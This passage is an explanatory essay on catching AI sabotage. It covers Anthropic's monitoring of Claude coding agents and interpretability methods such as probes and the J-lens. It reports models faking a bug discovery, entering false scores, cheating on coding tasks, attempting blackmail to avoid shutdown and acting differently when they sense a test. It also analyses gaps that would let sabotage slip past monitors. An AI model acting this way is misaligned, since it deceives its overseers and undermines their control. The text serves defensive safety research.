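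Anthropic acknowledges several gaps. It tested only the first stage, so it doesn't know how many real cases the second model removes or the summaries obscure. The monitor does not cover every way employees use Claude. Some unsupervised agents run outside a sandbox, and the monitors for the most common of these agents did not check for the kinds of sabotage in the report.

Anthropic also put only modest effort into checking whether employees report bad behaviour reliably, and it did not test how well its follow-up investigations work. It expects the investigations to catch blatant misconduct, but perhaps not subtle misconduct that leaves no clear proof. Staff are less likely to investigate rare failures with no clear path to catastrophe, such as a single harmful edit to a billing program.

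In its review, METR recommended that Anthropic extend the monitoring from 10% to closer to 100% and have people attack both the monitor and the pull-request review to find their weaknesses.

### Why most flags would be false

Sabotage is presumably very rare, so even an accurate monitor would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one edit in 100,000 is deliberately harmful, and the monitor flags 91% of harmful edits and 1% of harmless ones. (Only the 91% comes from Anthropic.) In 10 million edits, the monitor would flag 91 of the 100 harmful ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

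In terms of the earlier odds calculation, a flag multiplies the odds of sabotage by 91, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,100. That is strong evidence, but sabotage is still unlikely because the starting odds were so low.

| Recall | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 1% | About 1 in 1,100 |
| 100% | 1% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 91% | 0.1% | About 1 in 110 |
| 91% | 0.01% | About 1 in 12 |

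A tenfold reduction in false alarms would save the person who reads the flags about 90% of the work, while perfect recall would barely help her, so it makes sense for Anthropic to filter the flags before she sees them. If one flag in 1,100 is a real case, a week's 10,000 flags would contain about nine, and a researcher who picked 20 at random each week would come across one about once a year. With a good filter she would find real cases much more often, but a filter that removed them would leave her none to find, and Anthropic has not published a test of its filter.

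These numbers don't describe Anthropic's situation. Anthropic had found no serious sabotage in real use, and nobody knows how common deliberate harm is. The false alarm rate is also invented, and the research on code review suggests it could vary widely with the kind of edit.

Careless mistakes also complicate the calculation. Suppose one edit in 1,000 contains an accidental flaw that looks just like a deliberate one. The monitor would then find about 100 accidental flaws for every act of sabotage. About one flag in 12 would point to a real problem, so reviewing flags would be much more worthwhile, since the company would want to fix the accidental flaws anyway. But reviewers would get used to assuming that the flaws they confirmed were accidental, and they could easily mistake the one deliberate flaw for another accident.

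### One bad edit or twenty

If a monitor examines 10% of edits and catches 91% of the harmful ones it examines, its chance of catching a particular harmful edit is 0.10 × 0.91, or about 9%. With 20 independent harmful edits, the chance that it catches at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.091)²⁰, or about 85%.

The true figure for a single edit could be higher, because Anthropic's monitor reads the whole session up to the action it is examining and so can also come across an earlier edit. If the agent takes ten more actions after the harmful one, and each action has a separate 10% chance of selection, the monitor will see the harmful edit about 69% of the time. But the billing agent might stop after its edit, which would leave only the 10% chance that the edit itself is selected.

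The figure could also be lower, because the monitor is only the first stage. If the filter, the summary and the researcher each kept 90% of the real cases that reached them, overall recall would fall from 91% to 66%. The chance of catching any given edit would be less than 7%, and the chance of catching at least one of 20 would be about 75%. The 91% comes from a sample of 187 synthetic cases, which leaves a margin of error of several points either way. Edits by a newer model, or by one that has learned what the monitor tends to miss, could be harder to catch.

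The assumption that the 20 edits are independent may be the weakest part of the calculation. A model with a harmful habit would probably make the same kind of change each time. Suppose the monitor always recognizes 91% of the kinds of harmful edit and never recognizes the other 9%. If all 20 edits are the same kind, the chance of catching at least one falls from 85% to 80%, a small drop because most misses come from sampling. If the monitor examined every edit, as METR recommends, it would be almost certain to catch at least one of 20 independent edits, but it would still miss all 20 in 9% of cases if they were the same kind.

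A monitor from the same model family as the agent may be especially likely to share its blind spots. METR also notes that text which makes the agent misbehave might do the same to the monitor. For important reviews, METR recommends using several different language models so that one model's failure matters less.

Examining every edit would raise the chance of catching a single harmful one from 9% to 91%, again assuming that the later stages miss nothing. It would also raise the number of flags from about 10,000 a week to perhaps 100,000, so Anthropic would need a better filter or more people to read them.

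Anthropic argues that it doesn't have to catch most attempts to insert backdoors or sabotage safety research, because a few clear cases would be enough for it to search for others, restrict the model or withdraw it. This is a good argument if the model has to try many times and somebody recognizes the first case as deliberate. It is much less reassuring for a company that a single edit could seriously harm.

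## Can the model's internal activations show what the text does not?

Activations are the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Each layer updates a list of these numbers for every token. Whoever runs the model can record them, so a log can include more than the input and output. But even Gemma 3 1B, a small model, produces about six million of these numbers during a 200-token edit (26 layers × 1,152 numbers × 200 tokens), and a person can't interpret them just by looking at them.

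Researchers have turned activations into readable form and used them to detect some plans before the model wrote them down, as well as some signs of deception that never appeared in the text. It is much less clear that they could pick out one harmful edit among millions of honest ones.

### Four ways to read an activation

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How researchers check a reading |
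|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | An activation | A score for one chosen property | Change the activation along the probe's direction and watch the output |
| Feature and circuit tracing | The activations from one prompt | The active features, and a diagram of how they led to the output | Suppress one feature, add another and watch the output |
| Lens | An activation | A ranked list of single words | Swap one word's direction for another's and watch the output |
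| Natural language autoencoder | An activation | A description in sentences | Rebuild the activation from the description and compare |

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers collect labeled activations, for example from honest answers and from lies, and fit w and b so that one group scores high and the other low. Once fitted, the probe takes almost no compute to run.

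However, a probe can read information in places where the model doesn't depend on it. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studied a small model that takes six unwritten steps before it answers. The model did chained arithmetic with one intermediate result, which a probe could read at all six steps. The researchers then changed one of the inputs so that the model answered wrongly, and copied in activations from a correct run. Copying them in at the first step recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy, but copying them in at later steps recovered none. This technique, called activation patching, tests what the model's answer depends on much better than a probe does.

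A probe also finds only what someone has trained it to find. Sparse dictionary learning instead breaks activations into features, which are directions the method learns from the model's activations on a large collection of text. Only a few features are active at a time, and researchers work out what each one means from the passages that activate it most. Circuit tracing then links the features into a diagram of how one prompt led to one output. Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, and somebody still has to interpret the features.

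The other two methods produce words. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured how a small change to an activation affects what the model writes at that point and later, and averaged this over a thousand varied texts. This gives a matrix J for each layer, which converts an activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

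lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its last layer into tokens, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The top of the list contains words that the activation makes the model more likely to say at some point, even if it isn't about to say them.

To check a reading, the researchers swap the amounts of two words in an activation. If it contains five units of "spider" and one of "ant", they change it to one of "spider" and five of "ant" and leave the rest alone. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it normally answers 8 without writing "spider". After this swap, it answers 6. On 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

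A list of single words can't express how the words relate to one another. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that translates activations into ordinary sentences. One part of the system writes a description and another tries to reconstruct the activation from it, so a description that leaves out too much leads to a poor reconstruction. But a good reconstruction doesn't show that the model used the information, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods of this kind may produce statements with no basis in the activations. Researchers would still have to intervene on the model to test an important claim.

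### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. Features for possible rhyme words became active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the feature for one rhyme word at that point and added the feature for another, the line ended differently. The same change at other positions had no effect.

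Gurnee and colleagues found that a planned rhyme also affects the words that lead up to it. After a first line that ended in "night", Sonnet 4.5 planned to end the second on "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead. The change in the word before the rhyme shows that the model had already chosen the ending when it wrote that word.

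Other models may not do this to the same extent. *Where's the Plan?*, by Ma and Rui, tested models of many sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and did so better in larger models, but activation patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. *What's the Plan?* (2026), a separate study, reports that researchers could change the rhyme across many models by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations. The two findings may be compatible, since steering can have a stronger effect than a model's own activations, and a model that follows a plan researchers have added may not have made one of its own.

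### A short planning horizon

Longer plans are harder to find. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a type of probe called Tele-Lens to predict, from each point in a chain of thought, the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer. They used it on Qwen3-32B and on a smaller model they had trained for the study's 12 tasks.

One task was to say whether a certain digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a sequence. While the models were still counting, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Once they had counted the last digit, that probability rose to 97% for the specially trained model and 94% for Qwen3-32B. In another task, which asked whether two points in a network were connected, the probe could read the answer only once the model had traced a complete path.

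For questions about general knowledge, the probe could often partly predict the answer within the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues consider this early prediction a rough impression, because it was less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. The probe mostly failed to predict the length of the reasoning. It predicted it well on the digit-counting task, but there the length depends on the length of the question, which the model can see.

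These results are compatible with the rhyming results. Each occurrence of the digit flips the answer between even and odd, so the model has to keep track of a running result, and without written reasoning both models were close to guessing. Choosing a rhyme takes a single recall, which the model can do within a forward pass and then write towards the chosen word over the next half dozen tokens.

Weakening the permission check in the billing program may be more like choosing a rhyme than counting digits. If so, a short planning horizon wouldn't prevent the edit, although it does make elaborate schemes held entirely in the activations less likely. This is only an analogy, because these studies didn't test harmful code edits.

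### Words such as "secretly" and "fake"

Gurnee and colleagues ran a test closer to the billing edit, using a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. They gave it 40 ordinary coding prompts, including one that asked for a function to check credit card numbers. They made the model begin its reply with "I" and applied the J-lens at that word. For an ordinary version of the model, the words near the top of the J-lens list included "code", "request" and "prompt". For the cheating model, they included "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "hidden", although nothing in the prompt suggested deception.

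This could help a developer decide whether to release the model, but it would help much less in deciding which edit to reject, because the words appeared when the model was starting on ordinary requests. They seem to reflect a disposition, and a model with that disposition may still write many honest functions. The words were also common in an earlier version of the model, which had read documents about cheating but had not yet been through the training in which it learned to cheat. The signal was weaker in the first 20 tokens that the model wrote freely, which are closer to what a monitor would see in practice.

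Some readings did coincide with a particular act. In a coding session from the pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug it was asked to look for, then decided to add one to the code and present it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed its plan, and "fake" on the word "add", before the model had written any word that suggested deception. In another session, "manipulation" appeared while the model typed false numbers into a score file.

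Case studies like these can't show how often the same words appear during honest work, which is probably fairly often. When Opus 4.5 correctly recognized that some search results were a trick, the lens showed "fake", "fraud", "false" and "poison". A billing agent might well have "fraud" in its activations because it is writing a fraud check. The words alone don't show whether the model intends to deceive someone or has noticed that someone else might.

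### Habits that leave no words

The J-lens reads the part of a model's activations that Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space, but much of what a model does never passes through the J-space. This space typically holds about 25 active word directions at a time and never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish under the same swap. The model clearly still had the information about the language and could use it for such a routine task without the J-space. In another test, the model broke lines of text at the right width without any number appearing in the lens.

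Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practised harmful behaviour might also bypass the J-space. This limitation is serious because training could turn some kinds of sabotage into habits. If a model weakened checks in payment code as automatically as it continues a Spanish sentence, the lens might show nothing unusual. A probe might still detect the habit because it can use the whole activation, but someone would first have to know about the habit and collect examples of it.

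### Using activations in audits

Before releasing Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had interpretability researchers spend several person-weeks examining it, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated tools. The company thought this would probably have caught coherent misaligned goals active in many kinds of situation. It did not think the work was likely to catch misalignment that appears only in situations the researchers hadn't studied, and it expected narrow behaviours planted through poisoned training data to be especially hard to find.

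The experiments with the J-lens support both halves of that judgement. In one, Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system that graded it, and to hide this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its activations even when a user asked it to multiply 17 by 23, and never in those of a normal version of the model, so an auditor could have noticed this goal on almost any prompt. The cheating coding model, by contrast, showed no sign of deception on prompts unrelated to code, so an auditor who tested only ordinary conversation would have missed it.

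Activations can also help auditors assess models that behave well because they recognize a test. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and it often wrote that the situation was a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed directions such as "fake" and "fictional" from its activations, it mentioned the test far less and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran most of its important tests both with and without interventions meant to suppress awareness of being tested. Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the audit of Opus 4.6 also used natural language autoencoders, which revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

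These tools may make audits more thorough than several person-weeks of manual work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that automated auditors with access to such translations did better than other auditors at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without seeing its training data. But an audit can only examine the situations that human or automated auditors create. To catch a harmful edit in a situation nobody tested, the developer would have to read the model's activations while it works.

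### What it would take to catch a single edit

A probe is the obvious tool because it takes little enough compute to run on every call. The main difficulty is finding examples to train it on. Developers have no collection of real one-step sabotage, so they would have to use models instructed or trained to commit it. A probe trained on instructed models might learn to detect the instruction and then miss sabotage that nobody asked for. Models that sabotage by habit, such as those Treutlein and colleagues trained, would be a better source, but their activations may not resemble those of a model that became harmful in some other way.

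If all the harmful edits contain flaws and all the honest ones are clean, the probe may learn only to detect bad code. Gurnee and colleagues found with the J-lens that models can represent a bug internally when they see one. The developer would therefore need many honest but careless edits with the same flaws, so that only the intention differs. Even then, if the model acts purely out of habit, its activations may not contain an intention for the probe to detect.

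The probe would also need an extremely low false alarm rate, because sabotage is so rare. Suppose it checks every token and wrongly flags one in a million. If errors on different tokens are independent, a 200-token edit has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of a false alarm, so ten million honest edits would produce about 2,000 false alarms. A developer can at least measure this rate, because honest edits are plentiful. If 30,000 of them produced no false alarms, the developer could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 10,000 edits. The share of sabotage that the probe catches is much harder to measure without real cases.

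The billing company couldn't do any of this if it used Claude or GPT through the provider's servers, because it would receive only text. The provider could run a probe and return its score with each response, which would give the company's log an entry for what happened between input and output, but the company would have to trust the provider's tests of the probe. If the company instead ran an open model on its own machines, it could read the activations itself. Gurnee and colleagues have made J-lens readings available for some open models, and Anthropic has released natural language autoencoders for several popular ones. The company would still have to find out which readings distinguish a harmful edit to its billing program from an honest mistake.
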